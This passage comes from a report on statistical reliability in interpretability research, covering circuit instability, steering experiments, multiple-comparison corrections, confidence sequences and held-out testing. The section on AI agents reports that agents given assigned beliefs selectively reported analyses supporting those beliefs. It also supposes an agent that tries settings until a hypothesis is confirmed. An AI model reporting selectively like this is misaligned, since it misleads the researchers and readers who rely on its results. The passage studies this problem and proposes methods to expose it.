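| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
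| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over all sizes, discovered circuits disagree less than random ones (27.5% against 42.3%), so discovery finds some structure. This advantage holds only up to 200 edges. Larger random circuits touch nearly every component of the model, so they all get the same description and their agreement means little. The largest discovered circuits probably agree for the same reason. At every size up to 2,000 edges, discovered circuits disagree 34% to 58% of the time, and this range is a better guide than the overall average to the risk for a researcher who reports a circuit of ordinary size.

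All these figures come from one task in one small model. Mahale had preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Can different circuits do the same job?

Two circuits can share few edges and still carry out the same computation, because networks contain redundant pathways. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model saw a sequence of unrelated words in which the first five later reappeared, and had to predict the word that had followed them the first time. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, or 75 in total.

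In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, and circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band overlapped by only 38.5%. Yet a circuit extracted from one sample of a band worked almost as well on another sample of that band. The researchers also added the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits to a core shared by all the bands. Across the five models, the resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from.

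To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. In those models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

An overlap of 4% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 small solves the task in several different ways. Mahale anticipates this objection and replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than unrelated circuits of the same accuracy would.

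This reply is less convincing for the accurate circuits. Two circuits that each make only a few mistakes can make them on different prompts because of small differences, even when their main computation is the same. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* may show the same pattern. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, and two unrelated circuits with those accuracies would agree on 79% to 92%. The evidence that these circuits are interchangeable comes mainly from the transfer tests.

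The reply also has a problem at the low end of the range, where Mahale's least accurate circuits were right about 51% of the time. If the score only compares the two names in the prompt, this is close to random guessing, and two circuits whose answers are random will agree only by chance. The discovery method may partly explain the low accuracy. Mahale used edge attribution patching and related methods, which estimate each edge's effect from gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, which tests edges by ablating them one at a time. When they tried a gradient-based method at the same circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC.

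The two studies may both be right, because accurate circuits from one method can be interchangeable while circuits from different methods and metrics compute different things. Transfer tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits would give better evidence than kappa.

### Measuring and certifying stability

Researchers can measure some of this instability without running thousands of specifications. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that would change with a different sample of prompts. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated circuit discovery on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Overlap was about 0.8 when they used newly generated datasets or paraphrased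 prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average circuit in their own experiments is well below that threshold.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. The researchers tried seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median one. The circuits were tiny. In a task where the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, the lowest overlap was 0.086 (3 shared edges out of 35). For indirect object identification, it was 0.071 (1 out of 14). The two year-task circuits with that lowest overlap had almost the same error rate, about 20%, which is consistent with different circuits doing the same job. The circuits for indirect object identification disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explained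 much of its behaviour.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a method that guarantees a certain amount of stability. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include it will stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

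r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which the researchers used for image models, the guarantee covers a single change. They report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but by this formula each run would then have to delete almost 99% of the examples, which is practical only with a large dataset.

The certified circuits were also smaller. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they needed 12.9% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, while circuits from the ordinary method needed 30%. On the year task, the certified circuits needed 1% and the ordinary ones 4%.

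The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the metric, the ablation method or the discovery algorithm. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the sample of prompts affected the claim less than any other choice. Certification can therefore prevent a circuit from depending on a few particular prompts, but two researchers with different metrics could each certify a different circuit. Anani and colleagues also describe a method by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that certifies how faithfully a fixed circuit behaves when its inputs change slightly. So far, it works only on small image models.

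### What carries over to steering

Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of a steering experiment, but many of the choices closely resemble those in circuit discovery. Researchers select prompts in both, and the judge in a steering experiment plays much the same role as the evaluation metric in circuit discovery. Since the metric affected Mahale's claims more than any other setting, the judge would be a good choice to vary first.

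The 73.2% figure doesn't carry over to steering experiments. In circuit discovery, each specification can select a different set of edges, so researchers have to ask whether two circuits are the same explanation. In a steering experiment, the researcher can fix one direction and measure the same behaviour every time, so the results are numbers on a common scale, and their signs and sizes are easy to compare. Redundant pathways also matter less if the researcher claims only that steering has an effect, not that the model represents flattery in that direction.

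A steering multiverse should include only different ways to test the same claim. The flattery researcher's 864 possible experiments covered a dozen features, and experiments on different features test different claims. Each feature has 72 specifications, from six coefficients, two token positions, three sets of prompts and two judges. With 500 answers for each combination of coefficient, position and prompt set, the researcher would need to generate 18,000 answers per feature and score each with both judges.

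The coefficient needs separate treatment because it sets the size of the intervention. Finding no effect at a small coefficient doesn't contradict finding one at a larger coefficient. The researcher could plot the effect against the coefficient for each of the 12 combinations of the other choices, which would make it easy to spot a claim that holds for only one judge.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) includes a small check of this kind. It uses steering to compare models trained by different methods to have known traits, and sets the coefficient for each model according to how much steering it can tolerate before its text degrades. In an informal test, using the lowest of these coefficients for every model tended to reduce the high interpretability scores, but using the highest didn't raise the low ones. The choice of coefficient could therefore hide a real effect, but it didn't seem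 to create one where steering had revealed little. The check varied only this one choice, so it can't show how other choices would interact with it.

### AI agents widen the search

AI agents make it much cheaper to try alternative analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents real datasets and four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph describing its prior belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then chose one to report. This took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

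Agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who studied the same data. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next. They also widened it by choosing to report models that agreed with their assigned beliefs. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link with welfare attitudes.

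A reader who saw only one of the final reports would usually have had no obvious reason to distrust it. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 analyses. For a sample of 40, most of the human reviewers agreed that 31 had none.

These experiments used social and biomedical data, but agents can search through interpretability results in the same way. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) already tests AI agents on research with sparse autoencoders, including steering. An agent that starts from the hypothesis that a feature controls flattery could try different prompts and judges until one combination supports it, and give a sensible reason for each change.

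Miao and colleagues propose using agents to reveal the range of possible results as well. Their method, Agentic Bootstrap, runs many agents with opposing and neutral beliefs and records every model they fit. It discards analyses with major errors and uses the rest to judge how unusual a reported result is. For a reported result t₀, they calculate the m-value:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t₀, share with a result ≥ t₀)

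If a paper reports that steering raised flattery by 30 points, and 1% of the agents' analyses find an increase at least that large, the m-value is 0.02. Unlike a p-value, it describes how unusual the result is among the analyses people might have run on the same data.

On the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. The middle 95% of the results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of the results that human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same range, the expected share would be 5%. Miao and colleagues consider this difference consistent with selective reporting.

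A low m-value can also have an innocent explanation. If most agents use a judge that misclassifies politeness as flattery, a researcher with a more accurate judge may get an unusual result. A high m-value doesn't show that a result is true, since most analyses could share the same mistake. The value also depends on the agents and the beliefs they are given, although a second set of agents, using a different model, put 93% of the human results on the same side of 0.05.

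Other researchers are applying automated multiverse analysis to individual papers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) examines ten papers, plots each alternative estimate as a ratio to the published one, and shows which choices most often overturn the result. A steering paper could use the same format. But steering researchers usually write or select their own prompts, so agents working independently would change the data as well as the analysis. Calculating an m-value as Miao and colleagues define it would require giving every agent the same prompts. The researcher would still need a separate test on new prompts to find out whether the effect extends beyond the original ones.

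## Can multiple-comparison corrections handle thousands of features?

A researcher who tests thousands of features can use a multiple-comparison correction, which requires stronger evidence for each feature to keep the chance of any false success low across the whole search. In the flattery experiment, raising the threshold from 6 to 11 flattering answers out of 20 is enough to correct for testing all the features in an SAE of 32,768. But the correction works only if the researcher counts every test, and it doesn't help if the tests address the wrong claim.

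### Bonferroni: a stricter threshold for every test

To keep the family-wise error rate at or below α across K tests, the Bonferroni correction accepts a result only if

p ≤ α / K

Each useless feature then has a chance of at most α/K of passing, so K of them produce at most α false successes on average. The chance of at least one false success can't exceed that average, so it is also at most α. This argument doesn't require independent tests, so it also covers neighbouring coefficients and near-duplicate features.

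With α = 0.05 and 32,768 features, the Bonferroni threshold is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. If a useless feature produces flattery on 10% of prompts, the chance of 10 or more flattering answers out of 20 is 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold. The chance of 11 or more is 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, so a feature needs at least 11 flattering answers to pass.

The stricter threshold also rejects more real features. A feature that raises the flattery rate to 37% produces at least 6 flattering responses out of 20 about 80% of the time, but at least 11 only 8% of the time. Testing each feature on more prompts solves this problem.

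| Prompts per feature | Flattering answers required | Chance of passing if the true rate is 37% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 (55%) | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 27 (27%) | 99% | 6% |
| 500 | 85 (17%) | almost 100% | 96% |

A researcher can correct estimates of an effect's size in the same way. For any score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of prompts, n, that is enough to estimate the average to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more:

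n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends this formula for planning interpretability experiments. Estimating one feature's flattery rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 prompts. To have 95% confidence that the intervals for K features all hold at once, the researcher replaces δ with δ/K. This raises the requirement to about 2,120 prompts per feature for 1,000 features, 2,820 for 32,768, and 3,890 for the seven million combinations of settings counted earlier.

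The number of steered answers needed per feature grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K. Testing 1,000 features still takes 2.1 million steered answers, but mostly because there are 1,000 features to test instead of one. The correction only about triples the number. It also deals with the winner's curse, because the interval for the winning feature is valid even though the researcher picked that feature for its high score.

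Very small thresholds make the result sensitive to the assumed baseline. If useless features actually produce flattery on 15% of these prompts, a search of 32,768 features will yield, on average, about 1.3 false successes with scores of at least 11 out of 20. Comparing each feature with random directions avoids assuming a baseline, but getting a p-value small enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features would take at least 655,359 random directions.

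### Benjamini–Hochberg: a limit on the false share

Bonferroni suits a researcher with one headline claim to defend. A researcher who wants a list of promising features may be willing to accept a few false ones, as long as most of the list is real. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for this in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q:

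1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with q × k / m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below that threshold.
4. Select the features at that rank and every rank above it in the list.

Here is the procedure for ten features at q = 0.05, again with 20 prompts and a 10% baseline.

| Rank | Flattering answers | p-value | Threshold | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
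| 1 | 8 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 0.011 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 6 | 0.011 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 0.043 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 3 | 0.323 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 2 | 0.608 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 2 | 0.608 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 1 | 0.878 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0.878 | 0.050 | no |

Rank 3 is the last to meet its threshold, so the procedure selects the first three features, even though the one at rank 2 narrowly misses its own threshold. Bonferroni would apply 0.005 to every row and keep only the first feature, and an uncorrected test at 0.05 would keep four.

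If every feature with a p-value of t or less passes, m features will produce at most about m × t false successes. The procedure picks the largest t that keeps this number at or below a fraction q of the features that pass. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. To cover every kind of dependence, the researcher has to divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, a sum of about 11 for 32,768 features.

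The two methods differ more in a big search, such as the earlier example of 10,000 features, of which 100 really raise flattery from 10% to 37%.

| Rule | Flattering answers required, out of 20 | Real features found | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the search | 6 | 80 | 109 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.10 | 8 | 47 | 4 |
| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 | 11 | 8 | almost none |

The false discovery rate applies to the whole list. Suppose the researcher publishes only the three features with the most surprising effects out of the 51 that pass Benjamini–Hochberg. The expected share of false positives among those three could be far above 10%, because false positives may be more likely to look surprising.

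### Counting every try

Both corrections need the true number of tests. Suppose the researcher with a dozen flattery features runs all 864 possible experiments but counts them as only 12 tests, one per feature. Bonferroni for 12 tests sets the threshold at 7 flattering answers out of 20. If none of the features works and the experiments are independent, the chance that at least one of the 864 reaches 7 is 87%, although the researcher reports an error rate of 5%. The correct threshold for 864 tests is 10.

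The method fails when some tries went unrecorded, because neither the researcher nor the reader can recover K, the number of tries. A reader can still divide 0.05 by the reported p-value to find the largest number of tries at which the result would remain significant. Eight flattering answers out of 20 would remain significant for up to about 120 tries, and 11 out of 20 for up to about 70,000. If the researcher could plausibly have run more tries than that, the result isn't convincing.

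Automated searches can produce a log without extra effort. *SAEScientist-Bench*, in which AI agents search an SAE for the feature that best represents a given concept, recorded how many candidates each agent tested directly. The average ranged from about 14 to 80 per search, depending on the agent. Each agent submitted only one feature, so the submission alone would not have shown how many it had tested.

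A complete log isn't enough if the researcher designs each new try after reading earlier results on the same prompts, because the log leaves out the tries that different results would have led to. The researcher can instead write down the full grid of options beforehand and correct for every combination in it, including those that never run. The correction then holds whichever combinations the earlier results lead the researcher to try. For the grid of seven million combinations, the threshold is 13 flattering answers out of 20, only two more than for a single layer's 32,768 features.

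### Knockoffs: fake features as a control

A different approach estimates the number of false discoveries from the data. The Model-X knockoff method generates a fake feature, called a knockoff, for each real one. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but they are generated without looking at the outcome. Any knockoff that seems to predict the outcome must therefore do so by chance or through its correlation with real features.

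*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* used this method to find features that predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Estimating the correlations among all 32,768 features in the Pythia-70M SAE would take more sentences than the 4,096 in the study. Classical methods that invert a matrix also become unstable when there are very many features (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026, *High-Dimensional Statistics*). The study therefore kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation.

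A classifier then predicted sentiment from the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs together. If β is the classifier's weight on a feature and β̃ its weight on the knockoff, the feature's score is

W = |β| − |β̃|

A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of features with very negative scores estimates how many useless ones have equally large positive scores. For a 10% false discovery rate, the method selects every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

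(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

The threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 of the 512 features (25%). For the ratio to be at most 0.10, no more than 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The paper concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because the classifier already gets the same information from a similar feature. The published counts also suggest that the method missed some features that carry signal. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Features with no signal should split about evenly between positive and negative scores, so the surplus of at least 152 positive scores is a rough estimate of how many features carry some signal. The method selected 129, and up to a tenth of those may be false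 positives.

The paper also describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading. But useless features will get some negative scores by chance, and the method relies on those scores to estimate the false discovery rate.

Another weakness is that the study generated its knockoffs from a Gaussian approximation to the features, although its introduction claims that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of sentences. A Gaussian copy of such a feature is non-zero on practically every sentence, so it is a poor imitation, and the 10% figure is only approximate. Even with perfect knockoffs, 10% would be an average over repetitions of the experiment, not an upper limit for these 129 features.

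The study's main limitation for intervention research is that it tested only whether features predict a label. It didn't steer with or ablate any of the 129 features, so its false discovery rate doesn't apply to claims that they change what the model writes.

### Checking the results while the experiment runs

Even when testing a single feature, researchers can also inflate the error rate through optional stopping, which means checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. With a 5% test, someone who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 19% of the time.

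Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, uses confidence sequences to prevent repeated checking of the results from raising the error rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

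The simplest version treats each check as another comparison. It gives the check after n samples an error allowance of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These allowances add up to δ over an unlimited number of checks. Using δₙ in Hoeffding's formula gives a wide interval for each n. Estimating a rate to within 5 points takes about 4,170 prompts, compared with 740 when the researcher fixes the sample size.

A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against a proposed value for the true average. If the proposed value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method runs one game for every possible value and rules out each value for which the gambler reaches $20.

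Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each experiment patched the circuit's activations from the original prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the original behaviour returned, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives the number of samples the betting method needed to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90 or 0.95.

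| Attention heads in circuit | Estimated recovery | Samples to certify 0.90 | Samples to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the simpler method, the largest circuit needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90, and no circuit reached 0.95 within 2,000.

Confidence sequences let researchers choose when to stop sampling, but switching to another circuit or feature starts a new comparison. For K candidates, Asiaee suggests giving each an error allowance of δ/K, where δ is the total allowance, or dropping clearly poor candidates early to save computation. Each of the five GPT-2 circuits appears to have its own 95% guarantee, so a joint 95% guarantee would require 99% for each circuit and a few more samples.

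The guarantee also applies only to the interventions the researcher sampled. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed image classifier matched the original 98% of the time when the test swapped each internal unit with a probability of 10%, and 56% of the time when the probability was 50%. A researcher can use a confidence sequence to certify either number, but not to decide which test better reflects the claim. Asiaee describes the method as a way to estimate a chosen quantity, with no guarantee that the quantity captures the mechanism.

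### How much a shortlist can save

Researchers can reduce the number of tests by shortlisting features first. If they choose the shortlist without using the results of the final test, they need to correct only for the features on it. With a shortlist of 100, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, and 8 flattering answers out of 20 are enough to meet it.

Shortlisting helps only if the shortlist keeps enough of the real features. A feature with a true flattery rate of 37% has a 47% chance of reaching the 8 out of 20 required with a shortlist, but only an 8% chance of reaching the 11 required in a full search. A shortlist that keeps more than about one in six real features should therefore find more of them, on average, than a full search. A random shortlist of 100 would keep about one in 330.

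With 100 prompts per feature, the full search already detects 99% of such features. A shortlist could hardly improve on that, but it could reduce the number of answers needed from 3.3 million to 10,000. To make the shortlist, the researcher needs a score that predicts the effect of intervening on a feature. The usual scores measure when a feature is active, which is often a poor predictor of that effect.

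### Features that predict a behaviour but don't steer it

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to make Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, better at detecting medical emergencies in patient messages. They compared each SAE feature's activity on 144 hazardous and 256 harmless cases. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, 3,695 of the 16,384 features were significantly associated with hazards.

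The researchers then set the 20 strongest of these to their average level in cases where the model had correctly spotted a hazard. The model still missed all 79 hazards it had missed without steering, and it kept all 65 of its correct detections. Doubling the level made no difference.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But setting random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to show whether the chosen features mattered. Adding a random direction at a later layer did reverse 14 of these 144 answers, so the answers could be changed. The SAE was also unusual in that the researchers trained it only on text from the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token, so changing 20 may have done little.

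The 3,695 associations may not reflect medical danger. Physicians wrote 92% of the hazardous cases for the study, while 73% of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A feature that responded to this difference in writing style would be strongly associated with hazards. The correction could show that such an association was unlikely to be due to chance, but not why it existed.

*SAEScientist-Bench* tested ten AI agents, each of which searched for features representing 20 concepts among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The agents could write texts and see which features became active, but they couldn't try steering. The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.9 for features that experts had chosen. The best agent scored 31.5 at steering, against 57.8 for the experts. Some of the expert features came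 from public steering presets, which may have widened the steering gap.

The results for Portuguese show that a feature's activity can mislead in both directions about how well it steers. One agent's feature was much less active on Portuguese text than the expert feature and scored 4 for prominence, where 100 means parity with the expert. But it steered slightly better than the expert feature, scoring 89 to 85, so a shortlist of the most active features could have excluded a good candidate. Four other agents submitted features that, in a sample of six prompts, had no effect on whether the model wrote in Portuguese.

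### Why activity and effect come apart

Guo and colleagues explain the problem mathematically. Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal, and only the second affects the output. The first then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. No amount of observing the model on ordinary text can reveal this, because the two numbers differ only when someone intervenes.

The researcher can instead calculate the expected effect from the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when each activation changes slightly. If the intervention changes the activations H by Δ(H), and ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output F, the approximate average effect is

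α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Guo and colleagues call this the intervention's attribution. One backward pass, the calculation used to adjust weights in training, gives the gradient for a prompt, so the researcher can estimate the effects of many features without a separate steered run for each.

The tests used SAEs for four models, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For features selected by an activity-based method, the median attribution was only 3% to 5% as large as the effect implied by a linear probe. In single-feature ablations, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases where there was one, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as an error.

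In the most relevant experiment on shortlisting, researchers chose up to ten features per task on one set of prompts and ablated them on another. Ablating features with high attribution changed the output more than ablating features chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights, in every combination of model and task. Attribution did better than the more sophisticated activity-based method in three of the four models.

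The gradient describes small changes, so it becomes less reliable as steering gets stronger. At five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. The tasks also had short, known answers. Flattery has no single correct token, so a researcher would have to choose another quantity to take the gradient of, such as the probability of a prewritten flattering reply.

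### Trying each feature on one prompt

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* scores features with a small intervention experiment. To compute a feature's output score, the researchers identify the 20 tokens its direction should promote most, steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure whether those tokens become more likely. A separate input score measures whether the feature responds to the same tokens when they appear in text.

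In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones. Without filtering, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of a feature's promoted tokens. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 promoted tokens.

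A second test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered text expresses a concept, stays fluent and follows instructions. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but that figure compares its filtered features with scores other researchers had published for unfiltered ones. The paper's own unfiltered features scored higher than those, so the improvement from filtering alone was smaller.

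| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | Published score, unfiltered | Paper's own score, unfiltered | Paper's score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 over the paper's own baseline. That is still useful, and because the neutral prompt isn't used in the final test, a researcher can correct for only the shortlisted features. But the output score measures only whether a feature promotes its own tokens. A feature that makes the model write about coffee could pass, so a researcher studying flattery would need to score the features on words of praise instead.

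### Predicting steerability from geometry

Some scores don't require steering. Khan and colleagues asked whether the arrangement of an SAE's feature directions predicts how strongly a researcher has to steer. For each feature, they calculated the average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours and recorded the smallest steering coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

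Features in crowded regions tended to need smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B but only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The geometric scores barely predicted the coefficient itself. Khan and colleagues first removed features that had little effect on the output, so most of their results show which working features are easier to steer, not which features work. They suggest that steering with a crowded feature also pushes the model along its neighbours' directions. If so, the features that are easiest to steer may also be less specific.

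Geometry has been more successful at choosing layers. The ranking shortcut in *Sweep Less, Steer More* measures how well the steering direction at each layer separates examples with and without the behaviour:

d′ = |difference between the group averages| / √(average of the two group variances)

In multiple-choice tests of five behaviours in three models, the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three gave 97%. The researchers calculated d′ from training examples, chose among the three layers on validation questions and reported accuracy on a third set, so the test results didn't affect the shortlist.

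The method was least reliable for hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the best of the three shortlisted layers raised the share of desired answers from 36% to 66%, while the best layer overall reached 80%. Shortlisting layers mainly saves computation and does little to relax the correction. Cutting the search from 110 runs to 15 lowers the Bonferroni threshold in the flattery test only from 8 answers out of 20 to 7.

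## Do held-out prompts bound the risk?

A multiple-comparisons correction makes the threshold stricter to account for the search. Researchers can instead test the winning candidate on held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing it. This usually takes far fewer steered answers, and it works even if nobody recorded how many candidates were tried.

### Why a fresh sample works

Suppose the search has ended and the researcher has fixed the winning intervention, v̂. They draw n new prompts from the same population as the old ones, independently of everything that happened in the search. Let Y(x) be 1 if the steered answer to prompt x is flattering and 0 if it isn't, and let μ(v̂) be the true flattery rate under v̂. Then

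E[(Y(x₁) + … + Y(xₙ)) / n | search] = μ(v̂)

The vertical bar means that the average is over new prompts, with the search and its winner held fixed. The equation holds for any winner, so the held-out score is unbiased whether the researcher tried one feature or seven million. The equation fails for the original prompts because v̂ was selected partly for scoring well on them by chance.

In the search of 1,000 useless features at five coefficients, the best combinations of feature and coefficient produced about 8 flattering answers out of 20, or 40%. On 200 new prompts, one of these combinations should produce about 20 flattering answers, which matches the unsteered rate of 10%, and the count will fall between 12 and 28 about 96% of the time. A feature that really doubles the flattery rate might also have scored 8 out of 20 in the search, but it should produce about 40 flattering answers on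 the new prompts. The search took 100,000 steered answers, and telling these two features apart takes another 200 for each.

### Testing ten finalists

A researcher may want to test several candidates on the held-out prompts, in case the top one did well by chance. Testing ten finalists requires a correction for ten tests. The other 4,990 candidates don't add to the correction because they are never tested on those prompts.

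The table shows Bonferroni thresholds for 200 held-out prompts, with an overall error rate of 5%.

| Tests corrected for | Flattering answers required | Chance that a useless feature passes | Chance that a feature with a true rate of 20% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 4.3% | 99% |
| 10 | 33 | 0.3% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 41 | 0.0007% | 46% |

Correcting for all 5,000 tries would therefore reject about half the real features for no benefit. Correcting for the ten finalists is still necessary, because at the uncorrected threshold of 28 there is a 36% chance that at least one of ten useless finalists passes.

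The winner's curse also returns on a small scale if the researcher reports only the best of the ten finalists. If all ten features are useless, the best will still score about 26 or 27 flattering answers out of 200 on average, or 13%. The researcher can avoid this problem by reporting all ten scores or by testing the best feature again on new prompts.

### How many prompts to hold out

The number of held-out prompts depends on the smallest effect the researcher would care about. If the unsteered rate is p₀ and the steered rate is p₁, the number needed is approximately

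n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here z₁ is 1.64 for a one-sided test at 5%, or 2.58 for one at 0.5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With an unsteered rate of 10%, the formula gives these numbers of prompts per feature:

| Steered rate worth detecting | One feature | Each of ten finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 120 |
| 15% | 250 | 460 |
| 12% | 1,470 | 2,740 |

These figures apply when the researcher already knows the unsteered rate. If they have to estimate it from an equal number of unsteered answers, the first entry rises from 70 to about 160. A paired comparison can need fewer answers if the steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt tend to agree.

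The winning feature's score in the search is a poor basis for choosing the number of held-out prompts. A researcher who took its 40% at face value would conclude that about ten were enough. If the true rate was 20%, a test on ten prompts would detect the effect only 12% of the time, and the researcher would probably discard a feature that has a real effect.

Sampling more completions for the same prompt adds less information than adding new prompts. *LocUS* (2026), a study of steering through selected attention heads, sampled two completions for each of 615 test prompts in one of its tasks. If the scores of two completions for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,230 completions would provide about as much information as 820 independent ones.

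### Splitting the data three ways

A steering experiment usually involves two rounds of fitting before the test. The researcher first builds a direction or selects a feature, then chooses a layer and a coefficient for it. Prompts used in either round can't also be used as held-out test prompts.

Machine learning researchers handle this with three sets of data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers fit candidate models on a training set, compare them on a validation set and assess the chosen one on a test set. They can go back and forth between the first two as often as they like but should use the test set "once and only once". In a steering experiment, researchers would compute the direction from the training prompts, choose the layer and coefficient using the validation prompts, and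 report the result on the test prompts.

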